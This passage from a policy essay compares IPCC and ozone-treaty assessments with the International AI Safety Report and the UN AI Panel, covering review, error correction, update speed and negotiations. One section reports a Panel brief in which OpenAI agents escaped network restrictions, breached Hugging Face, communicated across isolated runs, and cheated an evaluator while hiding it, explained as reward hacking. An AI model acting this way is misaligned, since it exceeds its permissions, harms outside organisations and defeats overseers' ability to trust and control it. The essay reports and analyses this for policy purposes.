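That July, *Science* published three essays about the session, all by people who had worked on the report. *Political Implications of Data Presentation*, by Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, called the grouping of countries "perhaps the single most contentious issue" because of its link to commitments under the new agreement. The three thought authors should expect such consequences when they decide how to present data. *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries*, by David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, argued for better ways to classify countries than the old division into developed and developing.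 In *Mapmakers and Navigators, Facts and Values*, Jan Minx and Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the working group, compared authors to mapmakers and governments to navigators. They thought scientists should map the possible routes, including the values behind each one, and leave the choice to governments.

The authors could perhaps have saved some of the material by showing several groupings side by side, such as annual, historical and per-person emissions. But a government that expected to lose from one of the charts could still have blocked it. The deletion was a loss because few ministers read a technical summary. It was at least honest, because delegates left a gap where they disagreed instead of approving a misleading figure.

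### What approval gains and costs

Governments cannot easily disown a summary they have approved, so a negotiator who disputes a finding has to explain why their own delegation accepted it. Delegates also know what ministers will misunderstand, and their questions can expose unclear sentences before the summary is published.

*A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (2016), by Katharine Mach and colleagues, compares successive drafts and is the best evidence on critics' claim that approval dilutes the science. Summaries generally grew during government review and approval, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments. They shrank only in politically sensitive cases where consensus failed, as in Berlin. In the one summary the team followed through every stage, most revisions came before the approval session, when its authors were responding to written comments.

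A longer summary is not necessarily more informative, because delegates may add examples to please particular countries. Still, this evidence suggests that dilution is a serious risk for only a few subjects, mainly those that affect what each country must pay or do. If delegates had to approve the summary of an AI assessment, they would probably argue over findings that compare countries or name companies, and much less over how well a safety test works.

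The bargaining can also last so long that judgement suffers. In 2007, one person chaired the entire approval of the impacts report, including a final sitting of more than 24 hours. Some participants called it one of the worst meetings they had ever attended. Delegates who want to weaken a finding can keep talking until everyone else is tired.

The session delays the report by only a week or two. The two rounds of review before it take almost four months, not counting the time authors need to answer the comments.

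### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's most damaging mistake was in a chapter of its 2007 report on impacts, so line-by-line approval, which applies only to the summary, could not have caught it. The chapter, which covered Asia, said the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high", but glaciers of that size could not melt so quickly.

The authors had taken the date from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF. WWF had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* article reporting remarks by an Indian glaciologist. A 1996 study had projected that glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink severely by 2350, and somebody may have confused the two dates.

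The passage also contradicted itself. It gave the area of the Himalayan glaciers as three million hectares, which is 30,000 square kilometres. It then said this area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, when the glaciers were supposed to be gone.

Reviewers had questioned the statement. One pointed to research suggesting that some glaciers in the region were growing, and the authors replied that they had been unable to get hold of the papers. Japan's government asked how certain the statement was. The authors left the date in, and the review editors did not make them resolve the objections.

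In January 2010, the IPCC admitted that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence. The error had not reached the summary for policymakers, and the broader finding that glaciers were losing mass was still correct, but opponents of climate policy used the error to question the whole assessment.

The IPCC invited the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review its procedures. The council published its findings that August, as Hicks and Ward recount. It recommended that review editors make sure authors responded properly to comments, and that the IPCC set clearer rules for sources that had not been peer reviewed. It also called for a conflict-of-interest policy and an executive committee to act between plenary sessions.

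Governments adopted many of these reforms over the next two years. At a session in Kampala, they addressed the quality of the review process, anonymous review and the conduct of approval sessions (IPCC, 2011). Authors must now check the quality of every source before using it. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and blogs are never acceptable.

These rules would not have automatically excluded the 2035 date, because the authors cited a WWF report rather than the magazine. Somebody would still have had to follow the references back. Each report has thousands of sources, so authors cannot do this for every sentence, but they can do it for the most surprising ones.

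In May 2011, the IPCC also adopted a procedure for correcting errors. Anyone can report a suspected error to the secretariat. The leaders of the relevant working group decide whether to act, and consult the chapter's authors. If the authors deny the mistake, two bureau members and another expert examine the passage. If the dispute continues, it goes to at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. If the authors agree that there is an error but nobody can agree on a correction, the IPCC publishes a "contested erratum" that describes the problem. The procedure applies only to mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had, so nobody can use it to reopen a finding because of new research.

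### How the two AI assessments were reviewed and agreed

Because governments do not approve either AI assessment, outside review is the main check on the text. Outside specialists read early chapter drafts of the Safety Report. A combined draft then goes to the panel of government nominees, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.

This is a substantial review, and the 2026 edition names about 30 civil-society organisations that took part. Five of them, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employed one of the writers, so not all 30 were outsiders, though colleagues can be severe critics. Bengio and colleagues describe the process without mentioning review editors or the publication of comments and replies. Without these, an outsider cannot tell whether the writers ignored a good objection, as happened with the glacier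 passage.

The published report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. British and Indian ministers praised the report in forewords. These are useful signs of political support, but neither government has agreed to any particular finding.

The UN Panel had far less time. Its members first met in March 2026 and finished within about three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The two rounds of IPCC review alone would have taken longer. The Panel describes its report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so the broadest scrutiny will come after publication. That is defensible for a preliminary report, provided that people who quote it remember that it is preliminary.

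The Panel's "broad consensus" does not require any member to endorse every point, so no single member can block a finding, whereas a single government can in the IPCC. But readers could not tell if one sentence had the support of 35 members and another only 22. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a favourable commentary, credits the members with "a high degree of scientific consensus" on core issues, which is a stronger claim than the Panel made.

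Most published criticism of the Panel's report has concerned its independence and choice of evidence, which Tucker and colleagues questioned in July. The text also shows signs of haste. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". At least ten works appear twice among the 386 references, which makes the evidence look slightly broader than it is.

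The United Nations panel cites six references for a sentence about the problems of AI translation and language tools in African healthcare. Two of them have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one entry must be wrong. Another is a British parliamentary report on interpreters in courts. The sentence may well be true, since other studies in the list support parts of it. But the 2035 error entered the IPCC's report through a weak chain of references, and an outside reviewer could have found the problems in this list in an afternoon, before publication.

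The Panel has promised to update its report during the year. It would gain more trust by also saying how readers can report a mistake, who will judge the claim, and where the correction will appear.

### Checking a summary against its evidence

A reader doesn't need to be an expert to check a summary against the report. In an IPCC summary, each paragraph has references in curly brackets to the relevant chapter sections. The executive summary of the UN Panel's report has no references, so a reader has to search the main text for each claim. A striking statement that appears only in the summary is a reason for suspicion.

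The most common change is that a finding loses a condition, such as the country it applies to. The Panel's executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, without naming a country. The figure resembles a result by David Autor and colleagues, who found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. A minister in Kenya or Peru could easily mistake an American result for a global one.

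A summary may also replace the quantity that researchers measured with a more impressive one. The Panel reports that AI agents in automated chemistry laboratories have sped up the discovery of materials more than tenfold. The study it appears to rely on, by Fernando Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025), found that a new way of running experiments let such a laboratory collect at least ten times as much data as earlier automated methods. More data should speed up discovery, but the two are not the same. Readers should therefore check the summary's verb and unit, as well as its number, against the original study.

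Omissions are harder to notice, and one way to find them is to read the list of evidence gaps first and then look for each gap in the summary. For example, the Panel's executive summary lists biotechnology among the fields in which AI may help novices do harm. The Panel adds only near the end of the report that the extent of the risk from biological and chemical misuse remains "poorly understood".

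Readers of IPCC reports can also compare the approved summary with the last draft. If a chart from the draft is missing from the approved summary but the chapter behind it hasn't changed, the delegates probably removed the chart for political reasons, and it is worth looking up. The *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, an independent reporting service, records which governments objected to what.

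## Keeping the findings current

Experts writing an assessment have to stop reading new studies to finish it, and governments then use it until the next edition appears. A full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years by Oweke's figures, or five to seven according to the Reuters article *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). The last IPCC assessment came out in parts between 2021 and 2023, according to news.at's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*. IPBES needs about three years for an assessment. The Safety Report has appeared about once a year, and the UN Panel has to report every year.

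Even a yearly report can leave ministers with evidence more than a year old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) was planned from February to July 2025, used evidence published before December 2025, and was released on 3 February 2026, according to a summary of the same name by the think tank BISI (2026). If the next edition appears in February 2027, a minister reading the current one the month before will be reading about AI as it was about fourteen months earlier.

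### How much can change between editions

The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table applies this formula to the three publication cycles.

| Time between reports | Growth if the length doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months |
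|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Three years | 35 times | 512 times |
| Six years | about 1,250 times | about 262,000 times |

These figures compare the length of each cycle with the speed of the field and are not predictions of what AI will do. Both rates come from the same study, yet after six years their results differ by a factor of 210. Starting from tasks of 30 minutes, the slower rate leads to tasks that take a person about 16 working weeks, and the faster one to tasks that take about 65 working years. Nobody has a test for tasks that long, and computing power, money or training data could run short well before then. Doubling the length of the tasks a system can complete also does not make it twice as useful or twice as dangerous. The calculation supports only the conclusion that an AI assessment on the IPCC's timetable would, for most of the time until the next one,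 describe systems that people no longer use.

### Two figures from the July report

The Preliminary Report gives 88% as the best score on FrontierMath, the mathematics test. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the test's hardest level. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, then declared that tier saturated, meaning its scores can no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

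A careful update would say that AI systems have now solved nearly all of a harder set of problems, which is more informative than a new percentage. It would be wrong to say that the score rose by almost ten points, because the 88% probably refers to the easier tiers. Tier 4 also has only 43 problems, so each one is worth more than two percentage points. Epoch AI corrected the test in June after finding errors in 42% of its problems, so scores from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable.

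The other figure, the doubling time, has held up better. METR, which did the original study, calculated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March it corrected its method and cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of just over four months. The recent pace is therefore near the fast end of the Panel's range, while a doubling time of seven months fits the longer record since 2019.

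In May, METR estimated that the best model it had tested could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The next assessment may have no comparable figure to report, and readers could take its absence to mean that the trend has ended.

### Special reports, updates and briefs

The IPCC shortens the wait by publishing special reports on single subjects between its main assessments. Governments asked for the best-known one, on warming of 1.5°C, in December 2015 and received it in October 2018. A special report covers less ground but goes through the same reviews and line-by-line approval, so it still takes years. The only one planned for the current cycle is about climate change and cities. Governments are expected to consider it in March 2027, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its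 report timeline continues* (2026). That is more than three and a half years after the cycle began.

Bengio's team published two short Key Updates between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Safety Report, because a single annual report could not keep pace with the field. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. Almost four months before the full report, it informed governments that developers had added safeguards against biological misuse. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Both also helped prepare the 2026 edition, which had to assess the same developments.

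Joris de Mooij of New York University wrote in November that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had begun to issue thematic briefs (*Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, Center on International Cooperation, 2026). The Panel's website listed one at the end of September, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It came out on 21 September, less than ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

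Besides the attack, the brief describes how, between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel's members explain that training can produce such behaviour because developers reward a system for a high score, and the system may learn to exploit or interfere with the scoring instead of doing the task. More capable systems are better at finding such loopholes and at concealing what they do.

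The members do not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. They note that stopping these agents does not prove people could stop more capable ones, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. They describe how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems, for example through incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but make no recommendations.

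The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was less restrained in its press release, where it wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One company's lapse is limited evidence for such a broad claim, even combined with the wider research the members reviewed.

The brief also defines loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report. The Safety Report requires that control be hard or impossible to regain, while the brief requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which could be temporary. An official who reads one publication after the other might conclude that the danger had grown when only the definition had broadened, so each update should state which definition it uses and whether it has changed.

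### What speed costs

Authors who skip months of outside review can publish before a decision is made, but they will make more mistakes. Speed also affects who takes part. "If you have a process that goes very quickly … it wouldn't be inclusive," Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, told Reuters. Scientists at poorly funded institutions may need longer to publish their own research and to get leave for unpaid work on an assessment.

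The Panel labels its brief an "advance unedited version" and promises to post revisions at the same web address, with earlier versions listed below. Officials can therefore see that the text has changed, and they should give the version's date when quoting it. But journalists report the first version, and few will check the revisions.

Assessment bodies could reduce the conflict by handling findings differently depending on how quickly they go out of date. The best score on a test may be out of date within months, and a specialist can check it in minutes. A conclusion about whether such tests reveal dangerous behaviour takes much longer to check, but it may remain useful for years. Authors could therefore keep the scores in an online table updated monthly and save full review for the conclusions. A brief about a new incident should establish what happened and leave any revision of the general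 findings to the next full report.

### The dispute over the IPCC's next reports

Governments have failed at six meetings in a row since 2024 to agree on when the IPCC should publish the three working group reports of its seventh assessment. The date matters because the second global stocktake, the formal review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement, is due to end at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. The stocktake is meant to guide decisions on national targets and climate finance. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), some countries want all three reports published before then, while others want at least one published later.

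European governments, small island states and the least developed countries are in the first group. AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) reported that ministers from 35 countries signed a letter in October warning against separating the policy cycle from the science. They criticised "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases". Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, arguing that a rushed schedule would weaken the science, overload reviewers and exclude experts from developing countries.

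Delegates at the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa narrowed the options to four, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
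| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The four schedules barely differ on when the physical science report is due. Governments are arguing about the other two reports, which bear more directly on what countries should do and pay. Bomzan also says that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. If so, even the fastest schedule would deliver only the physical science report in time for that phase, and the other two would reach ministers just before the summit. The early schedules would therefore help the stocktake less than their supporters suggest, though a mitigation report in September 2028 would still be far more useful to negotiators than one in July 2029.

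It is reasonable to suspect some countries that export oil or burn a lot of coal of wanting the science to arrive late, but that does not explain Kenya's position. Kenya's complaint about unpaid work would be fair whatever other governments wanted. Zambia made the most practical suggestion, that the IPCC could meet the 2028 date and keep developing countries involved if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave those countries more support, as Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports.

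IPCC chair Jim Skea suspended the October meeting before governments had decided on the schedule or the budget. When it resumed online in December, governments agreed on a 2027 budget early on the 4th and put off the schedule until a March session in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC said it could continue all its planned work. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called this announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions". UA.News (2026), citing Climate Home News, reported that governments had postponed funding for some of the meetings that authors need to prepare the reports.

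Skea said in April that publication by the end of 2028 would be possible only if governments settled the schedule before the end of 2026. They have now missed that deadline. Unless it was too strict, at least one of the reports will probably come after the stocktake.

Governments cannot delay the UN Panel in this way, because it has no plenary. The Panel can hardly ask for more time itself, because it has to present its findings at the next Global Dialogue on 3–4 May 2027, ten months after the Preliminary Report, whether or not its first full report is ready.

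### Acting before the evidence is firm

Faster publication makes the evidence dilemma less severe but cannot remove it. Governments can still prepare for evidence they do not yet have.

Governments can decide in advance which observation will trigger which measure. For example, a government could announce that if independent investigators confirm two cases in one year of AI agents breaking out of a test and into another organisation's systems, developers must have outside inspectors check the isolation of such tests before running more of them. Ministers, companies and critics could then debate the threshold of two cases before they know which company the rule will affect, and officials could draft the rule without rushing. Without such a plan, they would start debating and drafting only after the second case, while the companies continued testing.

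A trigger for action is only as reliable as the measurement it depends on. If a government had decided to act once AI systems could complete 40-hour software tasks, it could not use METR's current tests to determine when that happened. The plan should therefore include what the government will do when nobody can measure the danger. It could adopt the precaution that developers took in 2025 over biological weapons, and require extra safeguards until somebody produces the missing evidence.

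Governments can also pay for that evidence, which is often cheaper than guessing. In the earlier example, a $5 billion programme would prevent an incident that would cost $100 billion. Suppose a minister thinks the chance of the incident is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is 5%, so the expected loss equals the price of the programme, and neither option is better on expected cost. If a study revealed the true figure, the minister would buy the programme for $5 billion at 9% and accept an expected loss of $1 billion at 1%. The average cost would fall from $5 billion to $3 billion, so the study is worth up to $2 billion. Real studies are less conclusive and therefore worth less, but most research on AI safety costs a tiny fraction of $2 billion.

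The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists research that would fill some of the gaps, including better tests of AI systems, secure facilities for running them, and monitoring of how AI spreads. The UN Panel's point about incidents suggests another priority, a shared reporting system. If no country sees enough incidents to recognise the patterns, such a system would give each government evidence it could not get on its own.

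When the evidence is weak, reversible measures are usually the better choice. A government can repeal a duty to report incidents, and a developer can remove a safeguard that proves unnecessary, but neither can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it. But some reversible measures are too mild for the danger. A reporting duty, for example, helps investigators after an attack but does little to prevent the first one.

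Critics of early regulation answer that rules are usually harder to reverse than they look. Companies that have paid to comply may defend a bad rule because it keeps out competitors, and officials may defend it because they administer it. Technical definitions can also go out of date. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold leaves out the computing power models use when they answer, and some recent progress in AI has come from increasing it.

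This is a serious objection to rules with fixed details and no end date. Legislators can reduce the danger by making a rule expire unless they renew it, or by leaving technical details to a regulator, as the AI Act does by allowing the European Commission to change the threshold. With an expiry date, a distracted parliament may let a good rule lapse, but the rule's supporters have to show that it works.

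Waiting can also make mistakes hard to undo. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Once schools, hospitals and ministries have built their work around a product, removing it becomes expensive, even if later research shows that it does harm. The critics are right that a government should be able to reverse its early measures, but they should also ask whether the habits and contracts that form while it waits can be reversed.

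## Using an assessment in international negotiations

Governments can write assessments into a treaty, as they did in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. They can also request an assessment during negotiations, as they did in Paris in 2015 for warming of 1.5°C. Experts can also present their findings to a forum that cannot make binding decisions, as the UN Panel does at the Global Dialogue on AI. Of these three examples, only the Montreal Protocol obliges governments to review their own rules after experts report.

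### From an ozone finding to a treaty change

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit the chemicals that destroy it, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The governments agreed to halve CFC production and consumption by the end of the 1990s. In Article 6, they also promised to review these limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to have panels of experts report before each review.

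The treaty made it fairly easy to act on what the experts found. The parties can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers through an "adjustment", which binds every party within months and needs no ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, a large enough majority can adopt the adjustment. To add a new chemical, they have to amend the treaty, and each country then decides whether to ratify the amendment.

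Governments set up four expert panels in October 1988, before the treaty was in force, to cover the science of ozone, the effects of ultraviolet radiation, substitute technologies, and economics. The UN Environment Programme's *Final Report* (1989) contains a draft synthesis of their work. The air then contained about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, and the ozone hole over Antarctica had begun to form at 1.5 to 2. Even if every country complied with the treaty, the level would double or triple during the next century, reaching three to six times the level at which the hole had appeared.

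The scientists said that one of the few ways to restore Antarctic ozone was to eliminate emissions of all the main CFCs, of halons (used in fire extinguishers), and of carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two solvents the treaty did not cover. They phrased this as a statement about consequences, as the IPCC's rule would later require, but it meant that a government could hardly keep the treaty as it was and also save the ozone layer.

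Delegates discussed the synthesis in Nairobi in late August and early September 1989. Mostafa Tolba, who led UNEP, proposed ending CFC production by 2000 and consumption by 2005, and several delegations wanted to go faster. Others complained that only two experts from developing countries had worked on the economic report, and that its conclusions did not reflect how heavily the cost of substitutes would fall on poorer countries. The delegates adopted the synthesis only provisionally.

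In London in June 1990, the parties decided "on the basis of assessments made pursuant to Article 6" (UNEP, *Annex I*, 1990) to limit each developed country's CFC consumption to 50% of its 1986 level from 1995, 15% from 1997 and zero from 2000. Halon consumption also had to reach zero in 2000, except for essential uses. In a separate amendment, the parties added controls on the two solvents and the remaining CFCs.

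The assessment was only one of the causes. Governments had already endorsed a phase-out by 2000 in the Helsinki declaration of May 1989, before the panels had finished, although much of the science was public by then. The experts' influence is clearer in the list of chemicals than in the phase-out date.

In London, too, the debate was mainly about money and technology rather than the science. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records long discussions of both, but general agreement that the ozone layer was in danger. Developing countries wanted help with the cost of replacing CFCs, and the parties set up a fund to provide it. The delegate of one major contributor said that nobody should treat the fund as a precedent for other negotiations.

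Experts' findings about substitutes mattered as much in the next round of negotiations. According to UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999), the panels found that substitutes would allow countries to end nearly all CFC use between 1995 and 1997. Governments meeting in Copenhagen in 1992 brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

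### The 1.5°C report

In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments went beyond their 2°C target by promising to try to limit warming to 1.5°C. Small island states, which could lose much of their land to rising seas, had campaigned for the lower figure for years. Governments set this goal before asking for most of the evidence about it. Scientists had published much less about 1.5°C than about 2°C, so the Paris conference invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emissions compatible with that limit.

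The IPCC approved the summary of its special report in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018. *Global Warming of 1.5°C* estimated that the world had already warmed by about 1°C and that warming would likely reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. The report projected that coral reefs would decline by 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. In scenarios that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from 2010 to 2030 and reached net zero around 2050.

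Two months later, at the COP24 climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, which means acknowledging that a document exists without approving of it. All four belong to the IPCC, whose members had approved the report's summary by consensus, although the American government had said at the time that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. So governments can still disown a summary they have approved, though approving it makes this harder.

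The conference worked by consensus, so the sentence was dropped. In their final decision, governments welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it, but did not state whether they accepted its findings.

Governments included the 2018 report's main numbers in a negotiated text anyway, three years later. In the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021, they recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% by 2030, relative to 2010, and to net zero around the middle of the century. The percentage, the baseline and both dates match the report, so they almost certainly came from it. But the pact does not require any particular country to make these cuts, and global emissions in 2021 were higher than in 2010.

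### Whether experts or national interests produced agreement

If the numbers in a negotiated text match those in an assessment, that shows where the sentence came from, but not that governments would have acted differently without the experts. Scholars have argued since the ozone treaty about whether experts change what governments do.

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) gives much of the credit for the CFC rules to an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who agree on what causes a problem and want similar policies. By Haas's account, atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials affected the timing and strictness of the rules. Their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because this changed the situation for every other government and company. DuPont's behaviour fits this account. In March 1988, within two weeks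 of a major scientific review that found ozone losses over populated latitudes, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, also told the US Senate that scientists had played a critical role, though negotiators may prefer to remember that they followed the evidence.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein explains the outcome by national interest. He compares the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission targets for developed countries. He argues that American decisions largely determined how each treaty fared, and that those decisions followed from what the United States expected to gain and lose. The estimates in the table come from the US Environmental Protection Agency for ozone and from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto. The two studies used different methods and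 prices, so only large differences between their estimates are meaningful.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| International assessment before signing | Yes, in 1986 | Yes, in 1990 and 1995 |
| Estimated cost to the United States | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Estimated benefit to the United States | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty | Yes | No |
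| American decision | Ratified unanimously | Never ratified |

On these figures, cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had joined. Negotiators usually need a treaty because each country would rather let the others pay, but the United States, the most important country in the ozone case, had no such incentive. Sunstein draws heavily on the economist Scott Barrett, who puts more weight than Sunstein does on enforcement and on the risk that polluting industries will move to countries outside a treaty. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions reduced that risk and gave outsiders a reason to join.

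The comparison suggests that countries' interests explain the outcomes better than the science does, because experts had assessed the science before both treaties and only one succeeded. Differences between countries also support this explanation. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, recall Sunstein's observation that Britain was reluctant to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but supported limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the reverse. Both countries had access to the same science, so it cannot explain why they disagreed.

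But the estimates depended on experts. Most of the $3,575 billion was the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer through the treaty, which nobody could have calculated without knowing how CFCs affect ozone and how ozone loss affects health. The 1989 panels, for example, predicted that every 1% loss of ozone would increase the less dangerous skin cancers by 3%. Haas and Sunstein therefore disagree less than they seem to. Scientists probably changed American officials' view of their country's interest, and the officials then acted on that view.

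Magraw (2008) objects that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. This objection is a good reason to distrust the Kyoto figures as a guide to what the United States should have done. It weakens Sunstein's explanation less, because that explanation requires only that officials believed such figures at the time.

Substitutes for CFCs came onto the market after governments had restricted CFCs. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, therefore disputes the view that the ozone problem was easy because substitutes were available. He writes that CFC producers resisted regulation for almost twenty years, partly by claiming that no affordable alternatives existed. UNEP's chronology supports him, since the first refrigerators using one of the main substitutes went on sale between 1990 and 1992. Delegates in Nairobi had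 explained that substitutes cost more than CFCs, so companies would not make them in quantity unless governments restricted CFCs.

Grundmann doubts Haas's account too. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not agreed on an explanation for the ozone hole. He thinks outspoken scientists and public attention mattered more than consensus, and that the IPCC made climate scientists too cautious to campaign. He points out that in the weeks before the Montreal signing, the *New York Times* ran eight articles on the subject and the German press two. But his figures for Kyoto weaken his argument. Between 15 November and 15 December 1997, a period that included the conference, the *New York Times* published 53 items matching his search and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published 50, yet the US Senate had already voted 95–0 against a treaty of that kind.

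He also describes how, in the early 1980s, different bodies produced six separate reports on the ozone layer, and industry concentrated on the differences between them. Robert Watson, who later chaired the IPCC, persuaded the scientists to write a single international assessment, which came out in 1986. Separate reports now cause the same problem for AI. A government that dislikes a finding can already quote the Safety Report against the UN Panel, for example on how to define loss of control.

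The ozone and climate cases suggest that an AI assessment will affect an agreement mainly by changing how much powerful governments think AI could harm them. Changing their view is harder than it was with CFCs, because the United States and China expect to gain a great deal from advanced AI, and nobody can yet estimate the losses from an AI catastrophe as well as doctors could estimate skin cancer cases from ozone loss.

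### The Safety Report at the AI summits

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023. Bengio's team published the interim Safety Report four days before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers there agreed that AI could pose severe risks by helping non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight. The interim report discusses both dangers. But governments had already named misuse and control as concerns at Bletchley, so the Seoul text is weak evidence that the report influenced the ministers.

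In Paris in February 2025, the French hosts broadened the agenda to jobs, culture and the environment. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused to sign, as did Britain, the Safety Report's main sponsor. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

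The Indian government called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and gave most of the programme to development, skills and access. The United States, China and Britain endorsed its declaration, whose initiatives are voluntary. "Secure and trusted AI" was one of seven themes. The summits had thus moved away from the Safety Report's subject while the evidence in the report was growing.

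Governments can support the Safety Report without accepting its findings, mainly by nominating an adviser. More than 30 countries and international organisations did so for the 2026 edition, including China, India, Japan, Germany, France, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Britain. *TIME* reported that the United States had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. A government with an adviser on the panel at least has an official who has read the text closely, which may be more useful in negotiations than a minister's praise.

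Timing also limited the report's influence on summit texts, because diplomats usually draft them over weeks or months.

| Assessment | Meeting | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone synthesis, September 1989 | London, June 1990 | More than nine months |
| IPCC report on 1.5°C, October 2018 | COP24, December 2018 | Eight weeks |
| Interim Safety Report, May 2024 | Seoul summit | Four days |
| First full Safety Report, January 2025 | Paris summit | Twelve days |
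| Second Safety Report, February 2026 | New Delhi summit | Thirteen days |
| UN Panel's Preliminary Report, July 2026 | Global Dialogue | Five days |

An assessment published a few days before a summit can provide material for speeches, but it can hardly change a declaration that officials have almost finished. Some officials saw drafts of the Safety Report before publication, which reduced the problem for their governments but not for countries without an adviser.

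### The first Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue to host discussions for up to two days a year, as Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* explains. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) set aside one hour for the UN Panel to present its report.

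The organisers had been consulting since January and had received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Over 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July.

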